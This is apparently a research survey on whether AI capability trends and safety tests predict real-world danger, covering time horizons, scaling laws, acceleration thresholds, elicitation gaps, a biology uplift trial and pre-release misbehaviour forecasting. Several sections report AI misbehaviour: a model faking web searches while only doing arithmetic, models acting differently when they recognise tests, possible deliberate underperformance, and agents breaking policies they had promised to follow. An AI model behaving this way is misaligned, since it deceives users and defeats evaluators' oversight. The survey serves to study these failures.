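The seven-month rule could have failed because of noise around a steady trend or because the trend itself changed. METR's straight line on a logarithmic scale has an R² of 0.98, but this does not show that the growth rate was steady. If horizons had grown with no noise and their growth rate had doubled for the last quarter of the period, a straight line through evenly spaced points would still have an R² of 0.98. Horizons grew so much overall, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, that a late change in the growth rate barely affects the fit.

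An average over the whole period can hide a change in the rate of progress in the same way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted one line to the 80% horizons of 32 systems from 2019 to November 2025 and found a doubling time of 6.8 months (interval 6.0 to 7.8). The interval describes uncertainty about the average rate, so it does not rule out a much faster rate at the end of the period.

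Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, which could explain part of the apparent speed-up. This could have exaggerated progress between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the systems of late 2024. It cannot explain the growth since February 2025, when the longest horizon was already an hour.

A different measure also shows faster growth. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α:

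expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

If researchers give models overlapping sets of tests, they can estimate all of these numbers together and compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They then fitted two connected lines to the capabilities of record-setting models over time. The lines fit the data best when they met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

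In Ho and colleagues' formula relating capability to METR's horizons, each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. The slower rate corresponds to a doubling time of 6.4 months and the faster one to 3.3 months. These doubling times agree well with METR's figures for the periods since 2019 and since 2024. The agreement is not independent evidence, because the formula comes from METR's horizons and many of the models are the same. But the ratio between the two rates, 1.95, comes from test scores alone.

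A method that searches for the best breakpoint will find one in any record, even if the rate is constant. Ho and colleagues checked this with simulated data. They counted an acceleration as detected when the later slope was at least twice the earlier one, and on average the method falsely detected one in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If a real acceleration had a prior probability of 50%, and the method never missed one, a detection would raise that probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.38), or 72%. The historical ratio of 1.95 is just below their cut-off of 2.

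Ho and colleagues also tested the trend on later data and found that a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the line would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. OpenAI released o1-preview that month, the first of the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues chose the date because it would be an especially hard test, so the error is not typical of other starting dates. Reasoning models are a plausible cause of the faster growth, although the estimated break came five months before o1-preview. With so few record-setting models, that estimate could easily be off by five months.

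The faster rate has persisted. On the rescaled public version of the index, Epoch gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra. The gain is about 15 points a year, the same rate Epoch had estimated for the period after April 2024. Together, the horizons and the index make a change of regime around 2024 more likely than a steady trend with noise. The index shows no sign of a second acceleration among publicly released models.

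### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a levelling-off about as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems up to November 2025:

h(t) = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

Here t is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Such a curve looks exponential at first, and its growth starts to slow at the inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling. Kwa and colleagues had considered this kind of curve and placed the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025.

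Part of this disagreement comes from how each team measured error. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as one on a three-minute horizon. Their curve follows the last few systems closely and has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR's curve was not designed to minimise squared error in the horizon. They also acknowledge that they scored both curves on the data used to fit them.

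New systems provide a better test. The longest horizons were about two hours in June 2025, so a curve with its inflection point then should level off at about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed that level by November 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared.

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which a system's horizon depends on the product of its basic capability and its reasoning ability. Each follows its own S-shaped curve, with estimated inflection points in November 2024 for basic capability and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Both curves were already far too low by February 2026, and the November reports of week-long tasks make a plateau in mid-2026 unlikely.

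Their wider argument holds despite these failures. They prove that when several technologies multiply one another's effects and mature one after another, overall capability can keep growing quickly until the last one matures. Past growth is then a poor guide to when growth will stop, because that depends on whether another breakthrough arrives. *METR time horizons now 10x year* makes the related prediction that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable fraction of computing budgets. Growth of ten times a year means doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal gives the same rate for November 2026, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

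A trend in test results can also continue without a matching trend in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI released on its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes the gap to a bias in testing, since tasks a program can grade tend to be more clear-cut than real work. His comparison covers four months at one company, but it tests the rule on the kind of work the forecasts are about.

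### From small models to large ones

Developers also extrapolate from small models to large ones, because large models are too expensive to train many times. They train a series of small models and fit a curve called a scaling law. The usual law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

loss = ε + ζ / p^ι + η / d^κ

where p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), d is the amount of training data, and the Greek letters are constants estimated from the small models. A low loss does not tell anyone whether a model can find security flaws, so a second formula connects loss to the score on a particular task:

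score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

If this formula holds, a plot of the score against exp(c × loss) is a straight line, which developers can extend to predict the scores of models with a lower loss.

In 2024 Samir Gadre and colleagues used a formula of this kind to predict the average error of two larger models over a set of tasks, from experiments that needed 20 times less computing. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the Gadre team's results separately for each of 46 tasks. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed the expected line closely. On the other 28, depending on the task, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear line, or had no trend. If the 46 tasks were a random sample of possible tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that follow the line would be 26% to 54%.

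The two findings are compatible, because departures in opposite directions cancel when averaged. If each of 46 tasks departed from its line by about 10 percentage points, independently of the others, the average would depart by only about 10/√46, or 1.5 points. A developer can therefore rely on the average to predict how good a model will be overall. But a safety evaluator usually wants to know about one ability, such as writing working malware, and the average makes any single ability look more predictable than it is.

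Small choices in an experiment's set-up can also change the trend. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure loss on a common body of text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code.

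They then compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and showed three with clearly different trends. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean line in the other's. The teams' set-ups differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one team's results showed no trend, but its models covered only a narrow range of losses. A trend appeared in the other team's results, which covered a wider range. Some apparent failures of the rule therefore occur because the inputs vary too little.

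The first step, predicting the loss of larger models from small ones, can fail when researchers try too few combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 combinations at each size, no law was visible, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. The law became clear with 64 and accurate with 256.

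Small models need this search because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 28% chance of finding a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A team that tries only a few settings makes its small models look worse than they are, and may overestimate how much size helps.

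Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as they were trained on the same data, even if their size and design differ. This makes small experiments useful for comparing designs. It does not predict the capabilities of a new, larger model, which will reach a loss that no existing model has reached. Developers also tend to change their training data between generations, and then even models with equal loss may differ in capability.

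### Danger thresholds based on a trend

AI companies have written trend extrapolation into their safety policies, because AI that speeds up AI research could advance faster than the safeguards meant to contain it. OpenAI's policy describes a model that makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, and Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

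Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum that outsiders could check. A company crosses the threshold if its models improve at least five times faster than trend over at least three months:

(Cₙ − Cₘ) / (tₙ − tₘ) ≥ 5 × r₀

where C is a model's score on a capability index, t is its release date, n is the newest model, m is an earlier one from at least three months before, and r₀ is the baseline rate. They suggest fitting the baseline to either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. It has to stay fixed. If progress doubled in speed every year and the baseline were always the previous year, the ratio would be 2 forever and the alarm would never sound.

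METR's doubling times depend heavily on the period chosen. Anterola and colleagues prefer the Epoch index because METR's tasks are nearly saturated, but applying the same rule to horizons would require the following growth.

| Baseline period | Doubling time | Five times faster | Growth in horizon needed within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 39 days | 5-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 26 days | 11-fold |
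| Since 2024 | 89 days | 18 days | 35-fold |

A later baseline includes more of the recent acceleration, so it demands a much larger jump before anyone has to act.

The choice could change the result in a real case. Anterola and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview with scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Scores rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. For the baseline, they used the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a rate of 16.4 points a year. The ratio is therefore 2.66, well below the threshold.

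But nearly all of that baseline period falls after the April 2024 break in Epoch's data. If Anthropic's models improved more slowly before the break by the same factor of 1.95, a baseline from that earlier period would give a ratio of 5.2, and Mythos Preview would cross the threshold. A line fitted to 2018–2024 would give a ratio of about 5, because only nine of the 84 months come after the break. Two baselines that the proposal allows could therefore give opposite results for the same model.

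The baseline is also subject to measurement error, because it rests on two scores that Anterola and colleagues read off a chart. If each score were off by one point in opposite directions, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.0. They also point out that the test can't detect acceleration caused by the newest model. That model couldn't help with research until it was built, so any acceleration it causes will show up only in its successors.

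Release dates add to the delay, since companies use new models internally before the public sees them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a METR investigation of Anthropic that had access to internal information. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could look like one jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change in speed, but that the internal models make this interpretation hard to defend. METR's baseline starts at about the time of the break, so a further doubling would be nearly four times the rate before the break.

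Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the acceleration threshold in its own policy. A doubling relative to METR's baseline would not cross the proposed common threshold, even though the two rules can describe the same amount of extra progress. Five times the normal rate for three months produces 15 months of progress in three, and twice the normal rate for a year produces 24 months in 12, so both gain 12 months. A company that kept up the doubled rate for ten years would end up ten years ahead of the trend without crossing the fivefold threshold.

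## What test results say about dangerous capability and behaviour in use

A test score matters for safety only if it predicts something outside the test. When a model fails a practice hacking task, evaluators often infer that it could not carry out a real attack. They may also infer that a model with a high score on a biology test can give a beginner real help in a laboratory, or that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. Researchers have only recently begun to check these rules of thumb against outcomes.

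### Failing a stand-in task

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they give it a stand-in task, such as breaking into a practice network. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers use these tasks. They list the ways a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for them, and try to get the model to succeed. If it succeeds, they hold it back or add protections; otherwise, they assume it probably lacks the dangerous capability.

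That assumption holds only if developers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm and evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. The stand-in task must also be a necessary step, so that any model able to do the dangerous task could do the stand-in too. An easier task is not always a necessary step. For example, a model that cannot find new flaws in software might still help someone break in with a stolen password.

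Whether a step is necessary also depends on the attacker. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to describe the attacker first and then test the abilities that would make a critical difference to him. Such an ability may remove a bottleneck, solve the hardest part of the work or let him operate on a much larger scale. A model's failure is reassuring only when the missing ability is a true bottleneck, since a model that cannot run a thousand attacks at once may still help with one. In the paper's main example, the attacker is a software developer employed at the facility he wants to harm. He can already program and knows the network, so a model's failure to scout a target from outside is not reassuring.

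A stand-in may also measure the wrong ability. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which a model must exploit a flaw in some code to retrieve hidden text. If the flaw was in the model's training data, or the model can look it up online, success shows only that it can exploit known flaws. Cutting off the internet prevents the search but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

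Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators need only outperform the attackers, and they can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own. Such a model might find a route to harm that no person would think of, or deliberately do badly on tests, so evaluators would need to know the true limit of its abilities.

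Developers extend the same reasoning to future models by testing for an easier ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The easier ability serves as a warning, which is useful only if it comes early enough. If the dangerous project takes people four times as long as the task that tests the easier ability, the time horizon has to double twice to get from one to the other. That would take about 7 months at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can show that the easier ability will come first, since both might emerge together.

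### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a test and the score it could reach with better tools, prompts or training, or with more computing power. Barnett and Thiergart give an example in a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). In one test on a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish the least a model can do, but not the most.

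In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores rise when models get more computing during a test. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far larger budgets than usual, counted in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads or writes), and let them submit answers repeatedly. The last column of the table gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

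| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
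| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench has more room for improvement than it seems to, because its budget rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

The results for hacking matter most for safety. The UK AI Security Institute tested ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A failure within that limit therefore doesn't show that the model would fail with more tokens. The institute also gave five models a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The oldest and the newest stopped improving before the limit, probably because the oldest had reached the end of its ability and the newest had already completed most of the steps.

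Newer models can also have a larger elicitation gap. As the budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate the capability of recent models more than that of older ones, and make progress look slower than it is.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they weren't. Hackers often get such feedback because they can see whether a break-in worked. But the study counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct, which overstates the help to someone who can't tell which answers are right.

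Good elicitation can be inexpensive. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) invited outsiders to enter AI systems in two hacking competitions, for prizes totalling $7,500. The AI teams ranked in the top 5% in a field of 400 teams and in the top 10% in a field of 8,000.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a test configuration unless it states how evaluators elicited them. Failing a test is still evidence that a model lacks a capability, and that evidence is stronger if more computing no longer improves the model's results and several different scaffolds have failed. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so even their flat curves show only that those methods had stopped helping.

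### Test scores and help for novices

By mid-2025, leading AI models outscored experts on tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. If those scores carried over to the laboratory, beginners with access to the models should have done much better there than beginners with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial.

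The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants attempted five tasks modelling work with viruses, and the main outcome was completing a core sequence of three. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

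Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between.

Success was rarer than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 12.3%. Under the standard formula for comparing two groups, an 80% chance of detecting that doubling would require about 400 people per group. The same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase in the success rate would require about 1,500 per group.

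Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The gains do not multiply across tasks. The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

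Other results also suggest that AI helped modestly. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

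The trial does provide evidence against a large effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. Based on the nine successes, a 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7, so they overestimated how many more beginners would succeed with AI. The predicted ratio of 2.25 is within the trial's interval for the ratio, so they could still be right about the proportional increase.

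Hong and colleagues suggest that tests overstate how much models help beginners because experts write the questions. A beginner may not know what to ask, or notice when an answer is wrong. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group requested the right ones no more often than the internet group. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better in cell culture, so more use alone may not have been enough to improve results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

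These results do not extend to 2026 models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real novice would.

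### Predicted and observed misbehaviour after release

Developers can check whether good behaviour in tests carries over to use by predicting how often a model will misbehave and comparing the prediction with the rate after release. A team at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. After release, the same grader counted how often the new model misbehaved in these ways in real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

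Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an existing test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. The existing test did so in 54%, little better than chance. Predicted and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew only how common each kind of misbehaviour usually is could also get a high correlation, as with rain forecasts pooled from different sites.

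A harder baseline to beat is the forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Rates changed at least 1.5-fold for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the simulation did better on 8 of these and on 3 of the other 9. The result on the kinds that changed makes the simulation look better than it is, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on cases selected for having changed.

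The largest error was for a behaviour the researchers call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for information. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error arose because the simulation did not match the conditions of real use closely enough. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched those conditions perfectly.

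The two counts could agree and both be wrong, because the same AI grader produced them. If the grader misses a subtle form of deception, it will miss it both before and after release. Simulations can also miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. By the rule of three, that clean result would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate.

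Outside evaluators can use the method too, but less accurately. When public conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced OpenAI's recent ones, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests from exam-style questions and similar cues. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

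A model's ability to tell tests from real use distorts test results to the extent that the model uses it without being asked and then acts differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of test cases, the measured misbehaviour rate will be 0.02%. If it misclassifies about 5% of real cases as tests, the rate in real use will be 1.9%, nearly a hundred times as high.

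GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated much less often when nobody asked it about tests. It did so in its written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases across two groups of behaviour tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. If the invented model changed its behaviour only in the 26.8% of cases where it mentioned a test, the test would show a rate of about 1.5%, fairly close to the rate in use. However, a model may recognise tests more often than it mentions them, since its written reasoning need not include everything that affects its answer.

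Simulated conversations largely avoid the problem because they begin with real ones. Their rates of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three of the study's measures. Simulation is harder for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, because evaluators must also imitate the files and services that the agent uses. In a trial with OpenAI's internal coding agents, another model tried to tell real work from simulated work. It mistook simulated work for real work 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. When the simulator had access to resources such as the original code, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

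### Questionnaires and agents' actions

Many safety tests are questionnaires that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that judging safety this way assumes both that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour as an agent and that this behaviour carries over from one situation to another.

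They concentrate on the first assumption. A questionnaire gives a short description that points out the moral issue, and often a few possible answers. An agent may have to discover the issue among hundreds of messages, and a harmful plan may consist of many steps that each look harmless. The agent also reacts to the results of its actions and can store information for later.

Some experiments support their argument. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in conversation often carry them out when working as agents. Another team found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and say nobody knows how much behaviour generally differs between the two settings.

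A model's promises can be accurate on average without helping to predict when it will break them. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents stated in every run that they were strongly committed to following a policy. Under pressure, the three models tested broke the policy in 2.9%, 5.5% and 6.2% of runs. Predicting compliance from the promise would have been right at least 93.8% of the time, but assuming compliance without asking would have been just as accurate. The promise added no predictive skill because agents also made it in the runs where they broke the policy.

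The choice of judge can also make self-reports look more accurate than they are. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. On one trait related to helpfulness, the correlation was 0.53 when AI models rated the behaviour and 0.18 when people rated the same samples. With only 25 models, the 95% interval around the lower figure runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

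People's answers to questionnaires also differ from what they do, as *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) points out. Psychologists can compare those answers with behaviour in daily life, and AI researchers have begun to make the same comparison for models. Most have built special scenarios to do this, but *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses records of agents in ordinary use.

### The missing outcome standard

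Checking a test's criterion validity means comparing the test with a trusted measure of the outcome. Finley could do this because observers reported tornadoes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. The review left out criterion validity because no established standard exists for any of these properties.

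The reviewers judged whether each study measured the intended property, covered all of it and would generalise to other settings. They gave no study a high rating for generalising. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They had no standard for checking their own rating rules.

The review found slightly more evidence against models having situational awareness (the ability to understand and act on their own circumstances) than for it. GPT-5.2's success at recognising tests does not directly contradict this, because the review covered models only up to mid-2025 and situational awareness also includes a model's knowledge of itself.

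A standard for checking safety tests is hard to create because researchers cannot responsibly let a system escape control to find out whether a test predicted it. Safety decisions also remove evidence, because a developer may withhold a model that does badly in a test or add safeguards to it, and then nobody learns what it would have done if released unchanged. The record of real use therefore consists mostly of models that passed.

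Even the rate of common misbehaviour changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that it typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Their study shows that developers can build a record for frequent, minor failures. Applying that record to rare, severe ones requires assuming that both kinds have similar causes.

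Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so their proposal could stop much of the most advanced AI development, even where no test had found a danger.

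## Testing a screening rule for AI systems, step by step

Developers often start with cheap automated tests and save expensive ones, such as laboratory studies or attacks by experts, for models that score high. They rely on the rule of thumb that a model with a low score on the cheap test can skip the full test. This rule is easier to check than most in AI safety, because anyone with the budget can give a cleared model the full test and see whether it flags the model as dangerous. The result shows how well the cheap test predicts the outcome of the full one. The full test may itself be wrong about danger in use, and nobody can safely find out whether a cleared model would have caused a disaster.

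### How developers word the rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clear version of the rule. Before release, every model it covers takes a set of automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If the model stays below them, an internal advisory group can decide that it has reached neither of the framework's two danger levels, High and Critical, and advise that nothing more needs to be done. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", which may include testing by experts or a laboratory study. The sections on testing give no numerical thresholds. The wording may also change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

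OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, states that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of capability. It also treats the best performance testers get from a model as a lower bound on what the model can do. These positions are in tension, because ruling out a capability requires an upper bound. OpenAI responds by adding safety margins, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

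Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also has two stages. Microsoft first runs benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, and repeats them at least every six months. Only models that show "frontier capabilities" go on to a deeper assessment. Microsoft describes making a concerted effort to bring out a model's full ability, including through further training and better tools, as part of this second stage. If the first stage uses weaker methods, it could underestimate a model that needs the deeper assessment.

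METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. It leaves the cut-off scores blank but lists reference scores beside them. On a test about laboratory protocols, for example, human experts score 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview scores 73.1%. A developer would set each cut-off well below the reference scores, and a model would need more intensive evaluation if it reached the cut-off on any test.

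Some developers compare a new model with an older one instead of using a fixed cut-off. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already evaluated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses a related argument. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, partly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of that model's disqualifying weaknesses.

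Such comparisons can leave the cut-off unclear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that a later model had not reached the same threshold, but complains that readers cannot tell what higher number would have met it. Without a stated cut-off, outsiders cannot count how often the rule was wrong.

### A worked example

The systems, scores and costs in the rest of this section are invented. An evaluator has a record of 200 evaluations in which her team ran the full test whatever the cheap test's score. The cheap test scores systems from 0 to 100, and the rule clears any that score below 40. It cleared 150 of the 200 systems, and the full test raised an alarm in 6 of those, or 4%.

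She suspects that the rule depends on elicitation. In 110 of the 150 cases, both tests used the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In the other 40, the screening test used a simpler set-up than the full test.

| Systems cleared by the rule | Number | Missed alarms | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tools in both tests | 110 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.02% to 5.0% |
| Simpler tools in the cheap test | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 4.2% to 26.8% |
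| All | 150 | 6 | 4.0% | 1.5% to 8.5% |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals. The upper limit is the rate at which a result this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance. For one missed alarm in 110, it is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)¹¹⁰ + 110p(1 − p)¹⁰⁹ = 0.025

which is 4.96%. The lower limit is the rate at which a result this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance.

The intervals for the two groups overlap slightly, but this does not settle whether the rates differ. Fisher's exact test addresses that question directly. If the tools made no difference, the six missed alarms would be scattered at random among the 150 systems. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance that at least five of the six would fall among the 40 systems tested with simpler tools is

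[C(40, 5) × C(110, 1) + C(40, 6)] / C(150, 6) = 0.0053

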